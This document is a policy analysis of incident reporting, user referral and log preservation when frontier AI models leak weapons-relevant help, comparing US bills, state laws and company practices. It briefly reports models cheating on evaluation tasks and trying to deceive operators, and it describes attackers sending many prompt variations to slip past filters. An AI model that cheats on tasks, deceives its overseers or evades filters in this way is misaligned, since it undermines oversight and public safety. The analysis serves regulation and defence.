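H.R. 9477 takes the most direct approach by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them to cause harm. A developer would have to report capabilities that could materially help someone develop, acquire or use CBRN or explosive weapons, or do so faster. The reporting duty covers capabilities that do this by "providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities", at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The developer in the invented case would have seen its model provide that kind of help, and would have seven days from the reviewer's discovery to report it.

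This test is closer to the real danger than the FRONTIER exclusion, because it concerns what people can do with the model's help rather than where else the facts appear. The clause also refers to "actors" in general, so the developer would not have to establish what this particular user already knew, which it can't do.

However, it has a drafting flaw. A capability is a lasting property of a model, so a developer might report at release that its model could help with biological weapons, and then argue that every later leak merely demonstrated what it had already disclosed. The bill's requirement to send supplementary reports when material information emerges would probably cover a serious leak, but a duty that carries penalties should be clearer. Congress could fix this by listing leaks as reportable events.

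The bill also covers near misses, where one of the listed harms was reasonably likely and was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. Its examples of such circumstances include a third party's conduct and a user's lack of skill or intent, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting simply because a user who received dangerous help was too incompetent to use it. But the clause applies only if something has prevented the harm. In the invented case, nobody knows whether anything has, so the duty to report depends on the capability clause.

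The near-miss clause also excludes attempts that safeguards block. The blocked chikungunya application would not have counted as a near miss, although the block led Anthropic to the platform behind the application. Leaving such attempts out of urgent reports is defensible, since a regulator does not need an alert each time a filter works. But that does not justify withholding them from the government altogether, given how much Anthropic learned from this one.

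The second remedy is to let an agency change the list of events through rulemaking, without waiting for new legislation. Arnold and Llerena favour this because nobody can yet specify which events will matter most, and because some will stop being informative once regulators understand them. H.R. 9477 would let the Secretary of Commerce add any capability or incident related to serious harm to national security or public safety, but the clause does not let the Secretary remove a listed event that has become routine.

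The FRONTIER bill's rulemaking power is much weaker on this point. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls it narrow, and the bill's text supports this. The Under Secretary could require more information in each report and raise the size thresholds that bring developers under the law. The reporting provisions don't let the Under Secretary add a new kind of incident, so a regulator who wanted to add leaks, which are missing, would have to ask Congress to change the law. Even a strong rulemaking power depends on an official who wants to use it, and consultation takes months. Rulemaking is a good way to refine a trigger, but it is risky to rely on it for known dangers that could be listed in the statute.

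Ortega's remedy is to require a report when an incident disproves a claim the developer made in its national security case. If the developer in the hypothetical example had claimed that its classifiers would stop sustained help with biological weapons, the activity on the three accounts would show that the claim was false, and the developer would have to report it. The reviewer could check this by comparing the logs with the national security case, without deciding whether the information was public or what the user intended.

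Ortega worried that a developer could avoid reporting by claiming little. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with any duty that depends on a risk assessment, because a company benefits from assessing less unless the law sets a minimum. The FRONTIER bill contains most of what is needed to fix this. It would require large developers to publish a framework that identifies thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and would direct the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for those frameworks. If one requirement were that developers make a claim about how they prevent CBRN leaks, they could no longer avoid the reporting duty by staying vague.

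These remedies work better together. Naming an event in the statute would cover the danger that legislators already know about, while a duty tied to the developer's claims would cover failures that legislators haven't thought of. The second remedy needs a regulator with the power to set minimum claims. Developers will resist this because a court could read any safety claim they had to put in writing.

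### Too many reports or reports that come too late

H.R. 9477 would also require reports when a model tries to deceive its operators or circumvent safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that trivial reports bury serious ones applies especially to this trigger. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The bill exempts behaviour that appears solely in a test designed to elicit it, but a developer with millions of users could still have something to report every day.

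CBRN leaks should be much less common. If OpenAI had reported all the hundreds of people in the Wall Street Journal's investigation, the government would have received at most two or three reports a day, which a few biologists could read. The number may grow as models and detection improve, but concern about too many reports is a weak reason to exclude leaks now.

In the invented case, the reviewer connects the accounts 44 days after the first session. A 72-hour deadline would then require a report by day 47, the seven-day deadline in H.R. 9477 by day 51, and California's 15-day deadline by day 59, if those laws covered the event. Even under the longest deadline, detection would account for about three-quarters of the total delay.

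Each of these deadlines runs from when the developer knows of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so none of them limits how long detection may take. Detection accounts for more of the delay than reporting does, whether the deadline is three days or fifteen. A short deadline still makes sense, because a brief notice takes little work and the extra days could matter if the user was about to buy equipment or travel. Reviewing linked accounts together each week will help much more.

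A very short deadline also has a drawback, because the first report of an incident is often wrong. The reviewer might have connected a third account that belongs to someone else. H.R. 9477 handles this well by requiring only what the developer knows at the time, directing the Secretary to design reporting around incomplete facts, and providing for supplementary reports. Arnold and Llerena likewise propose that developers send a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would distract staff from stopping the harm.

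They also propose periodic reports for events that need no immediate response, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. Blocked attempts such as the chikungunya application would fit in these reports. A quarterly report giving the number of attempts, the methods used and the safeguards that stopped them would show a regulator whether the problem was growing.

### What a report contains and who reads it

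A regulator that received only the minimum report required by state law would know that something had happened on a certain date, but would have little idea what to do next. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report on the Hugging Face breach should answer, and several apply directly to a leak: how the developer detected it, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether any harm is continuing. A report on a leak should also say what kind of help the user received and whether other accounts had used the same method.

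H.R. 9477 comes closest to this. It would require a developer to describe any safeguard failure and to name any known or suspected "threat actor". Because the Secretary could pass the report to intelligence agencies and the police, it would partly serve as a referral of the user. A developer that only suspected a scientist abroad would have seven days to decide whether to give that person's name to the US government. The bill would also require a "detailed description". It should specify that this means the type and seriousness of the help given, because a report that reproduced a weapons procedure would create another copy of it.

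The two bills also differ in how many people would learn of an incident. H.R. 9477 would require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving a supplementary report. The FRONTIER bill would require the Under Secretary to restrict reports to staff who specifically need them, but would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive them. An active investigation of a suspected weapons project would be safer if fewer people received the first notice, though neither arrangement is obviously wrong.

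Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise and resources for national security matters, and that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of internal model use. A report sent to an emergency office in California may never reach someone who can find out whether a foreign user has a laboratory. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by allowing confidential information to be shared with countries that have signed suitable agreements.

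### Federal pre-emption up to December 2026

The state duties could end if a federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. By late November 2026, the main federal attempts had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some federal broadband funds. It did not repeal any state law, so California's reporting duty still applied.

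The July FRONTIER bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, one of which is incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill covers laws already in force, although "enforce" suggests that the drafters meant to include them. The bill has no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' earlier discussion draft proposed to override state laws for three years.

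The July text has a worse defect for leaks. It bars states from legislating on the failure of a safety measure or any event that bears on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, yet its federal duty covers misuse only after the harm has occurred. The developer in the invented case would therefore have no federal duty to report, and California could not impose one.

For up to six months, developers might also have nowhere to send a federal report and no state duty to report instead. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the channel for federal reports, but its pre-emption section has no matching delay. In a statement on the site Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

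On 19 November Trahan published an outline that switches to "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Whether the expansion covers leaks without victims will depend on wording that nobody outside the negotiations has seen.

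A federal floor would require someone to decide whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. California's reporting duty would probably be preempted, because it allows 15 days instead of 72 hours and its definition requires injury, which the federal bill's does not. A future state law with a longer deadline but a broader definition of reportable events would be harder to classify. For leaks, the broader definition should count for more, since a 72-hour deadline has no effect if the developer doesn't have to report the event.

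Industry's main argument for a single national rule is that companies cannot follow fifty different ones. At the panel Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned that states could adopt conflicting definitions. So far, the three states use the same definition for incident reporting, and a developer can meet their different deadlines by following the shortest. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would also require incident reports. He objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", which applies even more strongly to a ban without an end date.

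Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. Its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns, however, that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. When New York's Act takes effect in January, it will require developers there to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but it will not require them to report a leak that has hurt nobody.

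## When a developer should tell the authorities about a user

A regulator can act on an incident report without knowing who the user was, whereas a user referral gives the police a person to investigate. A developer can correct a mistaken report by sending a second one, but by the time it corrects a mistaken referral, officers may already have searched someone's home.

A developer's referral can lead to a user's arrest and detention. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest in Brazil of a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty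 and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy, but if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged the father.

The developer in the hypothetical case could report the event on the day its reviewer connects the three accounts. Deciding whether to hand over the user's details is harder, because the developer knows what its model disclosed but almost nothing about why the user wanted it.

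### What US law lets a developer disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies may disclose people's messages. It covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Neither may knowingly disclose the contents of a customer's communications, or give the government a customer's name or address, unless an exception applies.

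The most relevant exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give message contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. A parallel clause covers account records. The exception permits a referral but doesn't require one. The danger doesn't have to be imminent. The 2001 version required "immediate danger", but Congress dropped "immediate" for message contents the following year.

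The developer in the invented case would have to believe that a user with dangerous knowledge, an unknown purpose and no known laboratory presents an emergency. The belief is defensible, and the Act requires only that it be held in good faith, but a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on it nine days after the user's last session.

Other exceptions help less. A provider may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that runs a classifier to find such conversations can hardly claim to have found them by accident. A provider may also disclose contents with the user's consent. A developer could argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy, but a court might doubt that a clause few people read gives the developer permission to call the police.

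The hypothetical user also lives abroad. The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States, so the emergency exception does not plainly cover sending conversations directly to a foreign police force. That may be why the Brazilian information went through the FBI. The same limit will apply to the direct point of contact that OpenAI has promised Canadian police.

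All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which is unsettled. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. She points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is on the other end, and search queries as contents. By that reasoning, both the user's prompt and the model's reply are contents. She also cites Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, specialists in digital surveillance, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a communication does not need a second person.

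Federal investigators appear to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so the law it cited isn't public.

One argument against applying the Stored Communications Act to chatbot companies is that they are parties to the conversation and do not carry or store messages for anyone else. Courts have put some companies in both of the Act's categories and others in neither, according to Mondaq's *Stored Communications Act*. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act probably prevents litigants from using civil subpoenas to get chats from AI providers, which would be true only if the Act covers those providers.

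Whether the Act covers chatbots determines who can create a duty to refer. If it does, a developer that refers a user without an emergency or another exception breaks federal law, and a state cannot require such a referral. Congress could add an exception, as it did for reports of child sexual abuse material. H.R. 9477, which would make developers name any suspected "threat actor", should state that it overrides the Act. Otherwise it could require a disclosure that the Act appears to forbid.

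### What the companies have promised

In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A small number of the flagged conversations that its staff review go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Users can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions, but this helps little if they first learn of a referral from a police officer.

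OpenAI's practice on reporting users has changed more than its wording. In 2025 a reviewer could report someone who represented an "imminent threat to others", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would refer the attacker's June 2025 account if it discovered the account today, under criteria that no longer require an explicit plan. OpenAI has therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same conversations under nearly the same wording, so the published threshold gives users and police little idea of what the company will do.

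Figures on referrals would help more, but OpenAI has published very few. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

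A separate policy covers requests from the police. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant for the contents of conversations and at least a subpoena for other account data, except in an emergency. It normally tells the user before it discloses anything. The officer must identify the account, so a request is of little use until the police suspect someone.

Anthropic has a similar policy on government requests, with an exception for an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Its consumer privacy policy is looser. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026), since 8 July 2026 it has allowed the company to share conversations with the police on its own good-faith belief, without a court order. It covers individual subscribers and free users but not business accounts or software developers' access, so it may not apply to people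 who use Claude through a reseller.

The July change alarmed some users. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post that the forum LessWrong rejected, lists preventing serious harm to "a person or property" among the permitted reasons for disclosing data, and calls this weaker than the company's promise to require a warrant. But that promise concerns police who ask for data, and the new clause also covers data that the company volunteers. The version that ConductAtlas quoted in May already let Anthropic disclose data when it judged this necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. If the Stored Communications Act covers Claude, a privacy policy can't extend the Act's emergency exception to property damage, although Anthropic might argue that its users had consented to the disclosure.

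Two recent referrals show how the discretion works in practice. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes a man who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged. Six weeks after the first case, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers read the messages and reported her. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

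Brinsa accepts that Anthropic had reason to call the police both times, but objects that the company has not published who decides, how quickly, or what threshold they apply. The San Francisco delay makes this a strong objection, since the threat reported on Tuesday was presumably already serious enough to report over the weekend.

Both users made explicit threats. Someone who quietly learns to make a weapon might never make such a threat, and neither company's written threshold depends on what a user has learned to make.

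### Two duties that already exist

US law already requires providers to report some of their users. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The statute uses the same two categories of provider as the Stored Communications Act, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers chatbots, but OpenAI and Anthropic report such material anyway.

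Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Much of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic first relied on hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and in the second half of the year it also used classifiers that can recognise new material. Its current reporting categories also include grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor, which require more judgement than matching an image.

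Across all providers, NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. With a good report, the police can trace the account and apply for a warrant to search a home, because the image is itself evidence of a crime and a hash match leaves little doubt about what it shows. They cannot do this millions of times a year, so they need reports that help them tell a child in danger now from an old picture in circulation. OpenAI has begun supplying child-safety investigators with AI tools, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The first tool helps investigators get through long chat logs, which suggests that reading the material already slows investigations.

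A conversation about a pathogen would give the police much less to act on than a report of child abuse material does. The conversation is usually lawful, and there is no database of known dangerous conversations to match it against. A duty to refer weapons cases would therefore have to produce far fewer reports than the child abuse system, each with a specialist's explanation of why the conversation matters. As in that system, all reports could go to a single recipient, so that companies don't have to guess which police force to call.

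Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A host must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". The duty applies whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. A host that cannot tell which member state is concerned must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

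This threshold is lower than either company's because suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent. If the invented user lived in France and Article 18 applied, five weeks of weapons-relevant biology under three accounts might well raise a suspicion of a crime. The developer would still have to consider whether the user was an ordinary scientist who was careless about accounts.

It is less clear whether a private chat counts as hosted information. Conversations that users share by link and custom chatbots that they publish fit the definition more easily, and OpenAI describes moderating both in its report under the Act. A saved chat history is also information stored for the user, but a company could argue that the storage is incidental to generating answers, so a legislature that wants to cover chatbots should name them in the law.

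### The problem with ordering a search

Both duties apply to what a company already knows. Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for abuse material, and the Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not a private company's scans of its own servers for its own purposes. If a law orders the scan, however, the company may become the government's agent, and the scan may amount to a warrantless search of every user. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), when it treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of them and strongly encouraged others.

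The Court then upheld those tests as a reasonable safety measure, so a compulsory scan would not automatically be unlawful. The government could argue that preventing a biological attack is also a safety measure. But courts are much less willing to allow a search without a warrant when its main purpose is to collect evidence for the police. A law that made developers scan all conversations and send users' names to the FBI would look a lot like that kind of search. If a judge saw it that way, prosecutors could lose the conversations as evidence, and perhaps whatever the police found by following them up.

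Whether the Constitution protects users' chats is also an open question, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, though the specialists on the panel it describes argued that the protection should apply. If courts decide that it does not apply, Congress would have more freedom to order scans. It would be unwise to base a duty on the assumption that chats are unprotected, because the first serious prosecution would test it.

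A safer law would require a developer to report the misuse it learns of to the authorities, but let it decide how to look for misuse. The weakness of this design is that a developer that never looks would have nothing to report. Legislators could separately require filters that block dangerous answers, since a filter can do that without identifying anybody to the police. A court might still treat the two requirements as one scheme if the same agency enforced both.

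The police could instead ask a judge to order the search. In a reverse warrant, they describe a prompt and require the company to identify everyone who entered it. Pfefferkorn warns that such warrants could spread as geofence warrants did. Geofence warrants, which make a company list every phone that was in a certain area, grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. In the invented case, a conventional warrant would be enough. The developer could report the event without naming anyone and let the police apply for the records of the three accounts. But a judge would want to know what the conversations contained, and the developer may not be allowed to disclose that outside an emergency.

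### How many innocent people a filter would flag

A duty to refer would affect far more people than those planning an attack. The rates in the following example are hypothetical. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and that one in every 10 million is planning mass violence, which makes 120 planners. A filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged innocent users to the authorities.

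| Stage | Real planners | Other users | Planners as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | About 119 | About 120,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Passed on after human review | About 107 | About 1,200 | About 1 in 12 |

The filter wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000, but nearly everyone it flags is innocent because innocent users vastly outnumber planners. Human review greatly improves the list but still leaves about 11 innocent people for each planner. The police would receive about 1,300 names a week. If the names were new each week, the system would refer more than 60,000 innocent people a year.

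The review would also be expensive. At ten minutes a conversation, 120,000 conversations a week would occupy about 500 full-time reviewers. Their work would be harder than the example suggests, because the innocent conversations that a good filter flags are the ones that look most like planning.

Making the filter catch every planner would add only one name to the final list. Reducing mistakes about innocent people matters far more. If reviewers passed on 0.1% of the innocent users instead of 1%, nearly half of the referred users would be real planners. A better filter would also help. According to Business Standard, a new image classifier in early internal tests at OpenAI found about as many abusive images as the old system while sending reviewers 48% fewer images. Halving the false flags in the example would raise the share of real planners on the final list from one in 12 to about one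 in seven. But if planners were ten times rarer, fewer than one referred user in 100 would be a real planner.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, or about 15 a week, far fewer than the 1,300 in the example. Either it finds many fewer suspicious conversations than the example assumes, or it requires much stronger evidence before calling the police. Its figures don't show which is true or how many planners it misses.

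The arithmetic favors a referral more in the invented case, where the reviewer has five weeks of linked conversations and the developer's biologists can judge how much help the user received. Very few users have received that much weapons-relevant help, and dangerous aims must be far more common among them than among all users. People with such aims may still be a minority of this group, because Anthropic's biological cases all involved working scientists, and Anthropic accused none of them of meaning harm.

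### Privacy and the duty to warn

People use chatbots to write crime fiction, play war games and work through thoughts they would never act on, and a filter can wrongly flag any of these as planning. These errors may also affect some groups more than others. CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, cited research showing that automated data filters disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people. That research covered images, so it doesn't show that a weapons classifier would have the same bias, but it is a reason to test the classifier for bias before the police act on its results.

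Fear of a referral could also keep people from seeking help. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites an Australian study which found that children may be more comfortable telling a chatbot about sexual abuse than telling a responsible adult. Children who expect the police to read the conversation may not tell anyone about the abuse.

The most serious objection is that a government might later misuse the reporting channel. "Illegal activity" can include protest, homosexuality or abortion, depending on the country and the year. A company that has built a team to send users' conversations about bombs to the police will find it harder to refuse when a new law adds other subjects. A duty to report only conversations about specified weapons would reduce this danger, though a later legislature could widen it.

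On the other hand, the developer may be the only one who knows. Police who already have a suspect can often get the conversations without the company's help. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which officers found incriminating ChatGPT conversations on a phone that the suspect had agreed to let them search. But nobody would have a reason to look at the invented user's phone.

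Therapists in many American states already have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. That duty began with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

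The comparison supports a limited duty. A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a developer's reviewer has only read some messages from a stranger, who may be writing fiction. *Tarasoff* also concerned an identifiable victim whom someone could have warned. A user who is learning to make a pathogen threatens nobody in particular, so only the authorities can act on a warning. The case also shows that telling the police may achieve nothing if they don't have enough information to act.

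### Imminent, credible or capable

Any duty to report needs a threshold, and the main candidates are imminence, credibility and capability. A threat is imminent if the harm could happen soon. It is credible if there is good reason to think that the person means it and could carry it out. A capability threshold would be met if the user can now do serious harm, whatever their intent.

| Threshold | What the developer must judge | Whom it would miss | Whom it would wrongly catch | The invented user |
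|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | How soon harm could happen | Anyone whose project will take months | People who make angry threats or bad jokes | Probably not referred |
| Credible | Whether the person means it and could do it | Careful users who hide their purpose | Writers and people with violent thoughts | Uncertain, because nobody knows the user's aim |
| Capable | What the user can now do | People with simple weapons and clear intent | Legitimate scientists | Probably referred |

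OpenAI requires a risk to be both imminent and credible before it tells the authorities about a user. Requiring imminence makes some sense for a shooting, since an attacker may need little preparation and local police can reach a home in minutes. But the requirement can fail even for shootings, as it did at Tumbler Ridge, where the attack came eight months after the user was banned.

Imminence is a poor test for biological weapons, because a warning is most useful in the months a user may spend acquiring materials and making them work. By the time an attack is imminent, the user may have stopped asking the chatbot for help. Under an imminence test, reviewers could do their job well and still ban people without telling the police, as OpenAI did in the cases the Wall Street Journal investigated.

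A threshold based on capability alone would be too broad. Developers would report vaccine researchers to the police for being skilled, and those researchers might move to open-weight models that nobody monitors. A better threshold for CBRN leaks would combine capability with some sign that the work is not what it appears to be, such as splitting it across accounts, lying about an institution, or continuing to ask for help with release after the stated research question was settled. None of these proves hostile intent. Anthropic's scientists also evaded its regional restrictions, so evading a sales rule should count for little by itself.

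The right recipient also depends on the threat. A local police officer can check whether someone who threatens a sheriff's office owns a gun, but can't assess five weeks of conversations about virology. CBRN referrals should go to a national unit with biologists and chemists, who could dismiss most of them without contacting the user. That would reduce the harm from each false referral and make a lower threshold for referral easier to justify.

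Under the combined test, the developer in the hypothetical case would refer its user to the authorities. The three accounts and the seriousness of the help would justify asking a specialist to look, but not an arrest. However, the developer could not safely send the conversations without the new exception from Congress, unless its lawyers were satisfied that this counted as an emergency.

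## Preserving records and tracing who received the information

The specialists who receive a referral will want to read the conversations, but the developer may have begun deleting them by then. OpenAI and Anthropic delete most business customers' conversations within 30 days. In the invented case, the reviewer connects the three accounts 44 days after the first session. The developer should therefore stop the deletion first, before deciding what the conversations mean.

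### Freezing the logs

Besides the text of the conversations, a useful freeze covers other records investigators need: sign-up and payment details, login times, network addresses, uploaded files and the misuse classifier's score for each message. The developer should also keep the exact versions of the model and its filters. If some answers are missing, engineers can put the user's surviving questions to the same model to estimate what it answered, though models word their answers differently each time. The right version may not stay available for long. The influenza researcher in Anthropic's report switched models partway through the project because the company had withdrawn the first one.

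How much text is still stored depends on the service. Anthropic publishes its retention periods for individuals in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. OpenAI lists its retention periods for businesses in its developer documentation.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Unflagged text left on day 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
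| Claude, individual plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | All, unless the user deleted early sessions |
| Claude, business software access | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | At most the last three of the five weeks |
| Claude, zero retention | Not stored once the model has answered | Up to 2 years | None |
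| ChatGPT, individual plans | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires | All, unless the user deleted early sessions |
| OpenAI, business software access | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | At most the last three of the five weeks |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not stored once the model has answered | Suspected child abuse images only | None |

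Investigators should assume they have at most 30 days to preserve conversation records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic by default stores no conversation text from its API, except for its most capable models. If individual users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep the chats for up to five years, but it removes identifying details first, so those copies are of little use for finding anyone.

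In the invented case, the developer has every session, which is consistent with a user who had individual plans and deleted nothing. If a more careful user had deleted each session after finishing it, the records from the first two weeks could be gone by day 44.

### Linking accounts and finding the people behind them

A shared payment card or device is fairly strong evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because hundreds of strangers may use the same proxy, a server that relays other people's traffic. Anthropic found that the orthopoxvirus reseller had logged in through the same proxies as a banned account farm, an operation that creates accounts in bulk. That connected the reseller to the farm, but it could not show which customer had asked for the grant application.

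The conversations themselves may provide better evidence that two accounts are linked. If both discuss the same unpublished measurements, or one takes up a problem where the other left off, the connection is hard to explain by chance. The developer should record how strong each link is, since police may otherwise treat a guess based on a shared address as an identification.

Linking accounts also exposes harmless conversations. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a drone swarm, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Investigators may need to know that those eight accounts exist, but they rarely need to read everything in them.

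One account can also serve many people, as the orthopoxvirus reseller's did. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought Kimi was answering. If one of them had received help with a weapon, Anthropic's records would have shown only a fraudulent account, and investigators would have had to ask Moonshot who the customer was.

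Resellers may also have copies of the answers. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save exchanges without telling their users, and that some resellers sell them to other AI companies as training data. A weapons-relevant answer could therefore reach a company that never requested it and be used to train its models. These copies could also help investigators fill gaps in the developer's logs, if the reseller cooperates.

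The developer must also check whether anyone else received similar help. Engineers could train a classifier on the leaked answers and run it over the stored logs. Searching for the same words would miss most cases, because the model phrases each answer differently. Engineers should also look at failed attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through, so a series of refusals may help engineers find the attempt that succeeded.

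This search covers everyone's conversations, so a person should read only the matches. It also cannot go back further than the logs. If another business customer had received the same help two months earlier and no filter had flagged it, the developer would probably never find out.

### Judging the help without spreading it

Reviewers then have to judge how much uplift the user received. The user's messages are a good place to start because they show what the person already knew, where they got stuck and whether they returned with results. Reviewers can then compare the plan as a whole with sources that were public at the time, since later publication doesn't make the earlier answer harmless.

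They can also check their reading against the model's known capabilities. In the influenza case, Anthropic estimated that the two models involved had given mainly clerical help, which fitted its view that they could not perform expert-level biology. The agreement makes the estimate more believable, though Anthropic was assessing its own product in both cases.

Everyone who reads a leaked procedure then has it, so few people should review it. Anthropic limits human review of the business conversations it retains to a small group of approved reviewers, and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. For a CBRN leak, the reviewers should also have government security clearance and work from an encrypted original that nobody edits. An engineer can compute a digital fingerprint of that original on the first day. Any later change would produce a different fingerprint, so a court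 could confirm that the evidence was intact without its staff reading the contents.

Comparing the material with published sources can leak it. A reviewer who pastes a passage into a search engine or a rival's chatbot has disclosed it to another company, so reviewers should use a library stored offline. Dividing the pages among specialists limits what each one sees, but at least one person has to read them all because the danger may lie in how the pages fit together. That person can describe in a written finding what kind of help the user received, how complete it was and how it compares with public sources, without repeating any instructions.

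### When the developer has no text to read

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer normally has no text to review. Consumer ChatGPT plans have never offered zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, but a dangerous user can still get it through a business. The chikungunya platform's customers continued to access Claude through zero-retention partners after Anthropic banned the platform's accounts.

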